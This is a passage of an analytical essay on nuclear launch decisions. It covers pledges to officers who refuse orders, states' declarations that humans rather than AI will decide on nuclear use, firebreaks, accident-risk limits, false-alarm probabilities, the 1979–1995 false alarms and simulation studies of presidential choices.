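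A targeted government can also take countermeasures. After the American leaflets of 1953, somebody jammed the Russian-language broadcasts of the offer, though not the Chinese or Korean ones. General Mark Clark, the American commander in Korea, believed that the communist air forces had begun to screen out disloyal pilots because their fighters had disappeared for eight days, but other reports describe large formations during that time and bad weather afterwards. After No Kum-Sok's defection, North Korea reportedly executed five of his fellow pilots.

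In a comment below Dobos's *Why Not Make Desertion Fast?*, one reader suggested that if enemy soldiers were paid to desert, their governments might respond by punishing deserters' families. A government could also punish the families of launch officers who disobeyed, or dismiss anyone who showed doubts. Colangelo and Hayes write that General Dougherty meant to send a message to the entire nuclear force when he forced Harold Hering out of the US Air Force.

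Purges are dangerous because a government can't easily distinguish an officer who would never retaliate from one who would question a strange order or a faulty sensor. A security service looking for unreliable officers might have removed Petrov for voicing his doubts about the satellites.

A government could instead rely on fewer people, or on none. An automatic system would restore confidence in retaliation after a foreign pledge had put it in doubt, but it would also remove the people who might catch a false alarm. In the break-even example, the pledge cut the chance of a launch on a false alarm from 10 to 5 per cent. If the targeted government responded with automation that raised that chance to 15 per cent, the pledge would cause one extra war every 1,000 years, even if it never prompted a deliberate first strike.

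States might automate their forces anyway, for example because they fear losing their leaders, so a foreign pledge would not be solely to blame. But a government's pledge to its own officers would have a considerable advantage over one from abroad, because the government would have no reason to take countermeasures against it.

### Pledges limited to false alarms and first use

A pledge could cover only refusals to act on a false alarm or to use nuclear weapons first. Officers would still have a duty to retaliate, and the pledge would give an adversary no reason to expect otherwise. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, quoted by Colangelo and Hayes, went further and pleaded with anyone in a position to launch never to do so, even in retaliation: "Don't send those codes, don't twist those keys." A limited pledge would avoid most of the harm described by the second premise, but only if officers could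 tell whether they were being ordered to respond to a real nuclear attack.

#### People who judge warnings

Suppose a government pays a warning officer if he calls an alarm false and turns out to be right. If he is wrong, he may well be dead, or his government may be unable to punish him. He therefore gains by calling every alarm false, however strong the evidence. Also paying him for correctly reporting a real attack would not solve this, because the government is unlikely to pay the reward after a nuclear attack.

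Promising not to punish officers who honestly report their doubts or take longer than the rules allow would work better than rewarding disobedience. Such a promise could have helped the American crews who lost their posts for taking eight minutes to cancel a false alarm. Unlike a reward, it would not give anyone a reason to dismiss strong evidence of an attack, although it might delay warnings of real attacks.

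#### People who prepare or order first use

Senior officers and advisers usually know why the president wants to launch. People further down may also know if first use requires visible preparation. A Russian officer moving a warhead out of storage during a war with Ukraine would probably know that nobody had used a nuclear weapon against Russia. He would also have hours or days to think. A limited pledge would be most useful in cases like this, because the officer could recognise that he was preparing for first use, and carrying out the order would depend on many people like him.

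The case would be less clear if he received the order after a report that an enemy was about to attack. He would know that no nuclear weapon had exploded, but his commanders might tell him that Russia would lose its ability to respond if it waited. The order would still be for first use, and he would have to decide whether to believe that the pledge covered it.

#### Crews who receive a coded order

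Missile crews have the least information for judging an order, because they can check whether it is authentic but not why the president gave it. They also have little time to find out. In the old Minuteman II system, the launch sequence took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

Robert Forsyth, a retired Royal Navy commander, described the same problem on submarines. In Scoop's *In Open Letter, Prominent Leaders Urge Nations to Adopt Policies* (2022), he said that submerged commanders "have no way of knowing why they have been ordered to fire" and that he had not been prepared to launch a first strike from his submarine in the 1970s. If he could not tell a first strike from retaliation, he could have been sure of avoiding a first strike only by refusing some orders to retaliate as well.

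A crew with no other information can follow one of two rules. If it fires unless it knows that no attack has happened, it will carry out a first strike that it doesn't recognise as one. If it refuses unless it knows that an attack has happened, it will withhold retaliation when communications are poor. A limited pledge that rewarded reasonable mistakes would push crews towards refusing, and an adversary could expect them to retaliate less often. A pledge that rewarded only correct guesses would leave the crew to bear the risk of guessing wrong, and would probably have little effect.

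A submarine commander could sometimes do better by waiting, since he might learn from radio broadcasts whether his country had survived. A crew in a missile silo under attack might not have time to wait.

A state could send its crews a separate signal when sensors detected nuclear explosions on its territory. A crew that received a launch order without the signal would know that it might be striking first or acting on a warning alone, and a pledge could protect it if it refused. But an enemy who blocked the signal could make a genuine order to retaliate look like a first strike, and crews protected by the pledge would then refuse to launch after a real attack.

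## Declarations that humans will decide on nuclear use

Since 2022, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made statements that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This promise is less demanding than protecting officers who refuse to launch, which would change who can stop a nuclear war. The statements differ in how much of the launch chain they cover, and none mentions a right to refuse.

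### In the loop, on the loop and full automation

A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot fire until a person tells it to. A human is "on the loop" if the machine can fire by itself but a person is watching and can stop it. Under full automation, the machine fires without approval and nobody can intervene. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, takes its definition of "in the loop" from the Pentagon, which in 2012 applied the term to weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise each target.

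The practical difference between being "in the loop" and "on the loop" is what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a leader is dead, cut off or still undecided when he needs to act, and nobody else can act for him. If he is in the loop, nothing launches without his approval, so a real attack goes unanswered at least 10 per cent of the time. If he is on the loop, the launch goes ahead unless he stops it, so a false alarm starts a war at least 10 per cent of the time.

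Many arrangements combine the two. Under James Winnefeld's proposal for a delayed launch order, the president is first in the loop, because nothing happens until he gives the order, and then on the loop, because the response goes ahead unless he cancels it. The Soviet Perimeter system apparently kept a person in its bunker in the loop but took the missile crews out.

Terms such as "in the loop" come from debates about conventional weapons, and they fit even those imperfectly. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain that the Pentagon now prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". One objection to "in the loop" is that it suggests a person controls the weapon all the way to its target. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile,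 so for most nuclear weapons human control ends at launch.

### What the states have promised

Britain's defence ministry made an early promise in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used artificial intelligence (AI). Two months later Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three states, Russia and China as nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association has collected the main statements since then.

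| Statement | What it promises | Part of the launch chain |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, Britain and France, August 2022** | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Advice, decision and execution |
| **US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022** | A human "in the loop" for the same range of actions, including those that end nuclear use | Advice, decision and execution |
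| **Biden and Xi, November 2024** | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| **US defence act for 2025, section 1638** | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Execution |
| **Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution** | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Decision |
| **China, November 2025** | Humans take "ultimate responsibility", and relevant weapons stay under human control | Weapons, and perhaps the decision |
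| **India, February 2026** | Decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | Decision |
| **Russia, report to the 2026 NPT conference** | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| **United States, May 2026** | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Advice and execution |

France cited the 2022 paper in its report to the 2026 conference. The association's list omits Israel and North Korea. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could not easily announce who controls them.

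The three Western states had trouble persuading others to adopt their wording. The United States put it in the first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI that it wanted many governments to sign, but the final version left it out, as Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, recounts in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected in private because they feared that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The wording returned in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. All three Western states and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint.

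Russia took longer to commit itself. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, who commands its missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because nobody had fully studied the technology. His objection was based on the state of AI, which could change. Russia took a firmer position in its 2026 report, calling its approach an "immutable constant".

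On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control of their command systems. It also asks them to affirm that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not binding, but it asks for more than the states have offered. None of them has publicly explained how it would put the principle into practice, and a machine that recommended a nuclear strike might arguably be initiating a decision. A 2026 assessment in War on the Rocks, an American defence policy website, called the movement towards agreement among nuclear states "modest progress".

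In September 2026, Xi Jinping visited the White House and urged that AI stay under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify.

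Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports no specific commitment on nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation. This understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden because it includes conventional attacks, but it is also weaker because a person who only watched a machine and could stop it would be "involved". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has said how the understanding will work.

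### Warning, advice and the final decision

A leader could keep the final decision and still depend on machines for everything he knew about an attack. If a president relied on one computer to determine whether missiles were on their way and another to list possible responses, then chose from the list, that would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement. The 2022 joint paper is more demanding because it covers actions that inform a decision, but only "critical" ones, and Su and colleagues note that no state has fully specified which actions are critical.

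The newest American wording may have weakened this part of the promise. The 2022 review required a human in the loop for all the critical actions, while the 2026 report requires one for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. A government could claim to satisfy the newer wording with one person at each stage. The 2026 report may only have abbreviated the earlier wording, since the Arms Control Association treats it as reaffirming the existing policy.

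The gap matters because armed forces want AI mainly for analysis and advice. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI, used to interpret large amounts of data, was "now integral" to the command's mission. Kimball fears that a president with minutes to act might receive a list of countermoves devised by an algorithm. Four days before the Biden–Xi statement, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argued that none of the main efforts to regulate military AI dealt adequately with systems that advise commanders.

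A promise to keep AI out of early warning altogether would have drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that AI could process satellite and radar data faster and so give leaders more time to think. A president with fifteen minutes instead of ten might be less likely to fire on a false alarm, provided the faster system was at least as accurate as the old one.

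The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is a useful test of the declarations' wording. A human was in the loop by the standard of most declarations, because no missile would have been launched without an order from Soviet leaders. But the computer automatically sent its alert to the general staff before Stanislav Petrov could judge it. Of the promises in the table, only those that cover "informing" might have prohibited this, and only if everyone agreed that forwarding an alert was a critical action.

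Perimeter would also have passed some of these tests. The Soviet Union could have signed the Biden–Xi statement in 1985, because an officer in a bunker made the last decision. Even the fully automatic version that the high command apparently rejected might have passed, since a leader who switched it on could say he had decided in advance. The American law's requirement for "positive human actions" would have been harder to meet because the missiles launched automatically, though a lawyer might argue that the bunker officer's action was enough.

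### Deciding is different from overriding

A state can promise that a human will decide on nuclear use and still require everyone below that person to obey. Several of the declarations seem to describe this arrangement. Britain promises *political* control. Russia's report refers to "strict oversight" by the country's highest military and political leaders. China says the purpose of human control is to prevent "unauthorized actions", which could include an officer's refusal to carry out an order.

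A government could increase human control in this sense by replacing its missile crews with machines. If the machines carried out the president's orders without fail, the president would have more control over the weapons, and nobody below him could stop a launch. The Biden–Xi statement would permit this. The American law probably would not, because it calls for positive human actions in carrying out the president's decision. A Minuteman officer performs such an action when he turns his key, but the Air Force expects him to turn it unconditionally, and it discharged Harold Hering for attaching conditions.

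States have come closer to recognising override in their talks on conventional autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN report on these talks, summarised by Su and colleagues, lists what human operators need to be able to do, including interrupt or switch off a system. If nuclear states applied the same rule to their warning systems, an officer in Petrov's position would have a recognised power to stop an alert. The rule would not help a crew member who received an authentic launch order, because he would be overriding the president rather than a machine.

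### What a declaration costs

A promise is informative if a state that intended to break it would lose something by making it. Most of the declarations are weak signals by that standard. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand nuclear launch over to machines, now or later. If that is right, governments have promised not to do something they did not want to do. Section 1638 would be somewhat harder to break, because Congress would have to change it or watch the president ignore it. But it is a statement of policy about what AI "should not" compromise and does not prohibit any particular machine.

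Whether a state with an automatic launch system would falsely declare that humans will decide on nuclear use depends on why it built the system. If it wanted to frighten its enemies, it would have to advertise the system, and it could not also claim that a human would decide. If it built the system secretly to reassure its own leaders, as the Soviet Union may have done with Perimeter, it could easily sign such a declaration. The declarations are therefore better evidence that a state will not openly threaten automatic launch than that it has no hidden system.

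Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has secretly automated its launch chain. It expects 95 per cent of states without such a system to sign a declaration, and 80 per cent of states with one. When the rival signs, the adversary's estimate falls only to about 8.6 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.935). If the declaration came with inspections, and only 20 per cent of states with a hidden system would still sign, a signature would lower the estimate to about 2.3 per cent.

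Under the same assumptions, refusing to sign the bare declaration would reveal more than signing it. It would raise his suspicion from 10 to about 31 per cent, unless the state had another reason for its silence, as Israel does.

### Who could detect a breach

States can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images cannot show whether a person or a computer program would order a launch after a warning. Kimball thinks states could check a freeze on missile launchers and bombers from a distance, since the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, but states have nothing comparable to count when checking for human control. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no means of verifying such control, and Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, find no simple way to do so.

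American intelligence tracked a test of Perimeter without recognising the system, which became known only when insiders talked to Bruce Blair. Engineers, officers and contractors are therefore the people most likely to expose a breach of a declaration, perhaps long after it began. A breach would be harder to detect in a state that punished them harshly for talking, so the same declaration should reassure an adversary less when it comes from a more secretive government.

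Allies learn little from these promises about whether the United States would defend them. They can infer that an American computer should not start a nuclear war on their behalf, but a president who keeps the decision may also decide not to fight. Su and colleagues suggest extending a declaration on human control beyond the nuclear states, partly because allies may have a say in nuclear decisions. This would give allies a reason to ask how the system worked, but not a veto.

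The declarations could affect a state's own officers more directly. A warning officer might cite the American promise about "informing" decisions if his superiors told him to forward whatever the computer reported. But the promise does not protect him from dismissal if he delays an alert, and none of the nine statements in the table covers what happens to missile crews who refuse orders.

### Reassurance against accidental war

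A declaration could reduce an adversary's fear that the other side's machines will fire by mistake, which would give the adversary less reason to attack first in a crisis. It need not make deliberate retaliation seem less likely, since a leader can intend to retaliate without delegating the decision to a machine.

The earlier figures for the retaliation threshold (a gain of 1, a loss of 99 from retaliation and a loss of 140 from being struck first) show how much this might matter. Suppose the adversary sees a 25 per cent chance of being struck, 10 points of which come from his fear of a machine's mistake. His expected loss from waiting is 35, so attacking is worthwhile if he puts the chance of retaliation below 36 per cent. He puts it at 33 per cent, so he should attack.

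Suppose his fear of the machine shrinks in the same proportion as his suspicion that it exists. A declaration alone lowers the threshold from 36 to about 34 per cent, and he should still attack. A declaration with inspections lowers it to about 25 per cent, and he should hold back. In this example, the reassurance works only because the inspections make him believe it.

If a state had no plan to automate, its declaration does not at first change the chance of a mistaken launch. It could still make later automation harder. An American official who wanted to build the "dead hand" that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 would now have to explain how it was consistent with section 1638. However, people were already deciding how to respond during the false alarms of the Cold War, so a promise to leave that decision to people would not have prevented any of those alarms.

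### The loss of bargaining power

A critic could object that the declarations give up a useful threat. In the survey experiments, British citizens and members of Parliament sometimes found an automated threat more credible or were less willing to defy it. A state that has promised that humans will decide cannot make such a threat without admitting it has broken its word. Its promise may also weaken Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance".

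The previous example left out this loss of credibility. Suppose the adversary thinks a leader would retaliate 26 per cent of the time, but a machine always would. If he sees a 10 per cent chance that the machine exists, he puts the overall chance of retaliation at about 33 per cent. Once inspections have reduced his suspicion to 2.3 per cent, that estimate falls to about 28 per cent. This is still above the new threshold of 25 per cent, so the declaration with inspections does more good than harm. If the fear of accidents were smaller, it could do more harm than good.

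A state that gives up the threat also stops being a target of it if its rivals make and keep the same promise. The bargain is less attractive to a state that thinks its forces are weaker. Saltini and Pan expect such states to accept more risk from AI if it lets them decide faster or catch up. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), a study of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, warns that fear of falling behind could push all five into adopting AI before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

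Defenders of the declarations can answer that nuclear threats have long depended on people, including American missile crews, British submarine commanders and, apparently, the officers in Perimeter's bunker. The states that sign are therefore giving up the threat to launch without a human decision, which none of them has openly made.

This is a good answer to the claim that deterrence needs automation. It is weaker because no one knows how many attacks human-run threats have prevented, and it assumes that future leaders will have about as much time to respond as past ones. It also does not show that deterrence can survive a right to refuse. The record of the American missile crews, for example, comes from people whom the Air Force selected and trained to obey.

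### Definitions and firebreaks

Most proposals for making the promises concrete begin with definitions. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for security agreements that turn the broad political principle into "operational safeguards". Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states discuss particular functions, such as early warning, targeting and advice to leaders, and identify the uses of AI in each that they find destabilising. This would avoid an argument over the phrase "meaningful human control", which Russia has objected to putting into international agreements because international law does not define it. Russia may be objecting to avoid limits, but it is right that the phrase is vague.

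States would first have to agree on what the command system includes. Su and colleagues found that China uses "command and control" mainly for software and technical applications, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for detecting an attack, planning a response and directing forces. A promise about "command and control" could therefore cover an American warning satellite but not its Chinese counterpart.

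Kimball's main technical proposal is the "firebreak", an automatic barrier that stops any action leading to nuclear use unless a human approves it. He would also keep AI that assists with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and bar AI from choosing targets, either in war plans or during a nuclear war. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the Arms Control Association and a research laboratory at Berkeley, aims to produce a list of specific options.

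A firebreak between Petrov's computer and the general staff would have helped modestly by giving him time to assess the alert before his superiors saw it. If governments leave the decision to humans, AI is more likely to cause a nuclear war through a person who believes the computer and approves the next step, and a firebreak would do less to prevent that.

Firebreaks can also block valid orders. If five independent barriers each had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly stopping an order to retaliate, at least one would do so almost 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98^5). An enemy might try to cause such a failure by cutting off the people whose approval the barriers required. States would therefore do better to put barriers between the warning computers and the launch system than to add many more approvals after a president has given an order.

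### Fail-safe reviews and a limit on accidents

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear systems for ways an accident, a technical fault or an intruder could cause an unauthorised or mistaken launch. The United States carried out such a review in 2022. Su and colleagues want future reviews to include AI model failures and threats to information security. A state can conduct a review without a treaty and without revealing its secrets. A review could therefore reduce the chance of a mistaken launch even if relations with rivals were terrible, but it would reassure them only if they heard about it and believed the result.

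States could share some of the remedies. Su and colleagues point to past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. A state that helps a rival install better devices reduces a danger to itself without having to inspect the rival's weapons.

Saltini and Pan would replace the promise of a human in the loop with a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch. In 1986, American nuclear regulators set a goal that large radioactive releases should happen less than once per million years of a reactor's operation, and left engineers some freedom in how to achieve it. Nuclear states could likewise agree to keep the chance of an accidental launch below, for example, one in ten million a year, whatever mixture of people and machines they used.

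Analysts would estimate the chance of an accidental war with an event tree, which follows a mistake through each safeguard that might catch it. Suppose a system produces false evidence of an attack once in ten years. Automatic checks miss it 1 time in 100, operators then miss it 1 time in 20, and the leader launches 1 time in 50. The chance of an accidental war is then one in a million a year (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02), ten times the limit. If the operators trusted the computer so much that they missed half of the errors that reached them, the chance would rise to one in 100,000 a year, even though there would still be a human in the loop.

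This explains what a human contributes more clearly than any of the declarations does, but the numbers it needs are hard to estimate reliably. No historical record could confirm a rate of one in ten million years, and any figure for the chance that a frightened leader would launch is little more than a guess. John Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no existing model or simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis. Saltini and Pan accept that states may fail to measure the risk, but think that trying would still show how little a promise of human control alone guarantees.

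A limit on accidents would also need a standard for retaliation, because a nuclear force that could never fire would meet the limit without deterring anyone.

### A binding agreement

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, published in *Arms Control Today* in September, Kimball (2026) calls on the major nuclear states to commit formally to keeping "effective human control", ideally in a binding agreement. Military officials would report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check that they followed good practice. He cites a July 2026 appeal from Rome in which Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts urged governments and AI developers to prevent the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations.

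Inspectors who could examine the software thoroughly might learn how to disable it. States could more safely let them check physical arrangements, for example that no cable runs from a warning computer to a launch system, or that two people must turn separate keys. Inspectors would learn only about the sites they visited on the days they visited, but a state that wanted to cheat would have to build and hide a second system, which is harder than changing a program.

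In a less ambitious plan, the European Leadership Network has proposed that states stop using the riskiest AI models in nuclear command until they agree on how to assess the danger. For less risky models, officials would hold bilateral talks on keeping human control, while experts outside government would discuss practical ways to ensure it.

Recent diplomacy gives little reason to expect a treaty soon. The 2026 NPT conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. In November, countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons committed to developing regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Those talks were not about nuclear weapons, but a state that resists binding rules for drones is unlikely to accept inspections of its launch system. Kimball had hoped that Trump and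 Xi would use their September summit to open talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear systems. They agreed instead to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in general.

Kimball also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. These steps would help a human decision-maker more than a better definition of the loop would, because they would give him time. But states seem to be moving the other way. Su and colleagues find that states with plans for launch under attack appear more committed to them than before, and that China may be acquiring the same ability. They quote Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel of the Chinese missile forces, as saying that China could react "within a few minutes". A Chinese leader with that option would be in the loop, as Xi has promised, but he might only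 have time to accept his warning system's assessment.

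## Human judgement in a nuclear crisis

People in the launch chain make a mistaken war less likely if they can tell false warnings from real ones, have time to do so, and are willing to reject a warning from the system. Even then, how much their judgement helps depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. A leader who has time only to accept a warning provides no additional check on it.

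### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate sensor can give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of quiet periods, and an attack comes in only one period in 10,000. A million periods would then contain 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and 999,900 quiet periods, which would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real.

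In a severe crisis, an attack might come in one period in 100. A million such periods would produce 9,900 real alarms and 990 false ones, so 91 per cent of alarms would be real. A president should therefore find the same alarm convincing in a crisis but doubtful in peacetime.

In general, if q is the chance of an attack before the alarm, d is the share of attacks the sensor detects and f is its rate of false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real is

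dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

Adding a second sensor changes the results greatly. The last two columns below assume that it is as good as the first and that the two fail independently.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one sensor's alarm | If the second sensor agrees | If the second sensor detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

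If one sensor raises an alarm and a second detects nothing, the alarm is almost certainly false in peacetime, but in a crisis there is still a 9 per cent chance of attack. That is the same chance as in peacetime when judging from the first sensor's alarm alone.

Nobody can measure q, because no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack. A leader has to guess, and a frightened leader will guess high. An adversary can raise the guess by putting forces on alert, even if it means only to deter him. An alert can therefore make a later false alarm more persuasive without affecting any sensor.

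An adversary might attack when relations are calm, hoping that warning officers will dismiss the alarm. The adversary would gain little if the other side could still retaliate with enough surviving weapons.

### What an officer adds

Suppose a warning officer examines every alarm, confirming 95 per cent of the real attacks and wrongly confirming 10 per cent of the false alarms. He would dismiss about 900 false alarms and 5 real attacks over the million peacetime periods, and about 890 false alarms and 495 real attacks over the million crisis periods. His accuracy is the same in both, but for every real attack he dismisses, he correctly dismisses about 180 false alarms in peacetime and fewer than two in a crisis.

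A president should therefore read the same report differently in peacetime and in a crisis. When the officer dismisses an alarm, the remaining chance of an attack is about half of one per cent in peacetime and 36 per cent in a crisis. A president who could retaliate days later from submarines might accept the 36 per cent risk and wait, while one who expected to lose most of his weapons might not.

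The officer's accuracy also depends on how much time he has. If hurrying him raised the share of false alarms he confirms from 10 to 30 per cent, about 200 more would reach the president over the million peacetime periods.

### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into an operational computer. Fighters took off, but officers checked with the satellite and radar sites and learned within minutes that none had detected a launch.

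On 3 June 1980, American warning screens again showed an attack, though the number of missiles kept changing for no apparent reason. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip had caused the false alarm, and it caused a second one on 6 June.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine, and it set off an alarm. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. After a few minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to a launch.

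In 1979 and 1980 the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so officers could find it by asking the people who ran the sensors. That would not have worked in 1995, because the radar crew had detected a real rocket, and a second sensor might have detected it too. To tell that it was not an attack, the Russians needed either the Norwegian notice or a few more minutes of tracking.

All three alarms also came when an attack was fairly unlikely. Relations between Washington and Moscow were bad in 1980 and good in 1995, but the two were not in direct confrontation on any of these dates. The record shows that people can catch false alarms in such conditions. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to the same warnings during a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, when they would have good reason to believe them.

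*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have accepted the simulated attack of 1979 as real. A realistic training tape contains the same data that sensors would produce in a real attack, so somebody has to look beyond those data to recognise the mistake. Designers would also have to train the system largely on simulated attacks, which might make it especially prone to mistake an exercise for an attack.

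The argument depends on where the system gets its data. It could not have detected the error if its data came from the computer running the tape, but with its own line to every radar and satellite station, it could have detected the contradiction faster than the officers did.

### A president with fifteen minutes

Warning officers only advise the president. To study what a president might do with their advice, political scientist Sharon Weiner and Hamburg researcher Moritz Kütt designed a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with them on the project.

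Each participant plays the president in a simulation and learns that missiles are on their way. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the president has 15 minutes to choose a response, and the retaliatory strikes on offer would kill between 5 and 45 million people. A Guardian journalist who tried the simulation was advised to delegate launch authority to the vice-president in case he died, according to a report reposted by ISPR as *15 minutes to save the world*. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the launch codes.

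Kütt told the Guardian that the great majority of participants so far had chosen one of the three strikes, and very few had decided not to respond. Riles gives a lower figure in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a later interview with Weiner, where she writes that two-thirds chose to launch, even when warned that the alarm might be false. The study consisted of an experiment and two controlled observations, so the two descriptions may refer to different groups.

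In the abstract published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike. Weiner told Riles that people under pressure fell back on familiar phrases and institutional habits, and tried to protect military assets before human lives.

If presidents launched in response to two-thirds of the alarms that reached them, and only 9 per cent of those alarms were real, about 61 of every 100 alarms would start a war by mistake. But people who put on a headset to experience a nuclear crisis expect an attack, so they may reasonably believe that the alarm is almost certainly real. They also know that nobody will die. The two-thirds figure is better evidence that a deadline and a list of strikes do not make most people cautious than it is of what a president would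 do. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews, which could help other researchers separate these explanations.

Most of Weiner and Kütt's participants were willing to fire before any warhead had landed. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who doubts, as Gregory Kavka did, that a leader would retaliate. An adversary who put the chance of retaliation at two-thirds would hold back in all but the most severe crises.

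The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review proposed measures to "maximize the time available to the President", according to NTI, an American non-profit. But the review rejected lowering the alert rates of missiles and submarines, because in a crisis an adversary might attack before the forces were back on alert.

### When the menu shapes the choice

More time would not remove every distortion. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults about using nuclear weapons first in an imaginary war. In the scenario, Iran has attacked the United States, which is expected to win a difficult ground war but could end it sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Different groups read different estimates of American deaths if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, or read no estimate. Respondents then chose between continuing the ground war and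 dropping the bomb, which would kill 100,000 civilians in half the cases and 2 million in the other half.

Support for the bomb rose with the number of American troops at risk, and even 100 expected deaths raised it sharply. Later in the survey, everyone chose again, this time among both bombs and the ground war. Many now described the smaller strike as humane because a worse one was also an option. Of the 1,482 people who had first considered the larger bomb, 259 switched from it to the smaller one. But seeing both bombs together led 59 respondents who had supported a strike to choose the ground war instead.

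Respondents who considered it important that one bomb killed fewer people were on average 46 percentage points more likely to choose that bomb. This figure probably overstates the effect of the comparison, because respondents rated its importance after choosing and may have been justifying their choice.

The study involved no warning and no deadline, and the public does not order nuclear strikes. But the president also chooses from a list of options. In The Nuclear Biscuit, a strike that kills 5 million people might look moderate beside one that kills 45 million. Slovic and colleagues recommend that every list include genuine non-nuclear options, that procedures guarantee time and organised dissent, and that no single person have the authority to order nuclear use. Requiring several people to agree would weaken deterrence less if the rule covered only first use.

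### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

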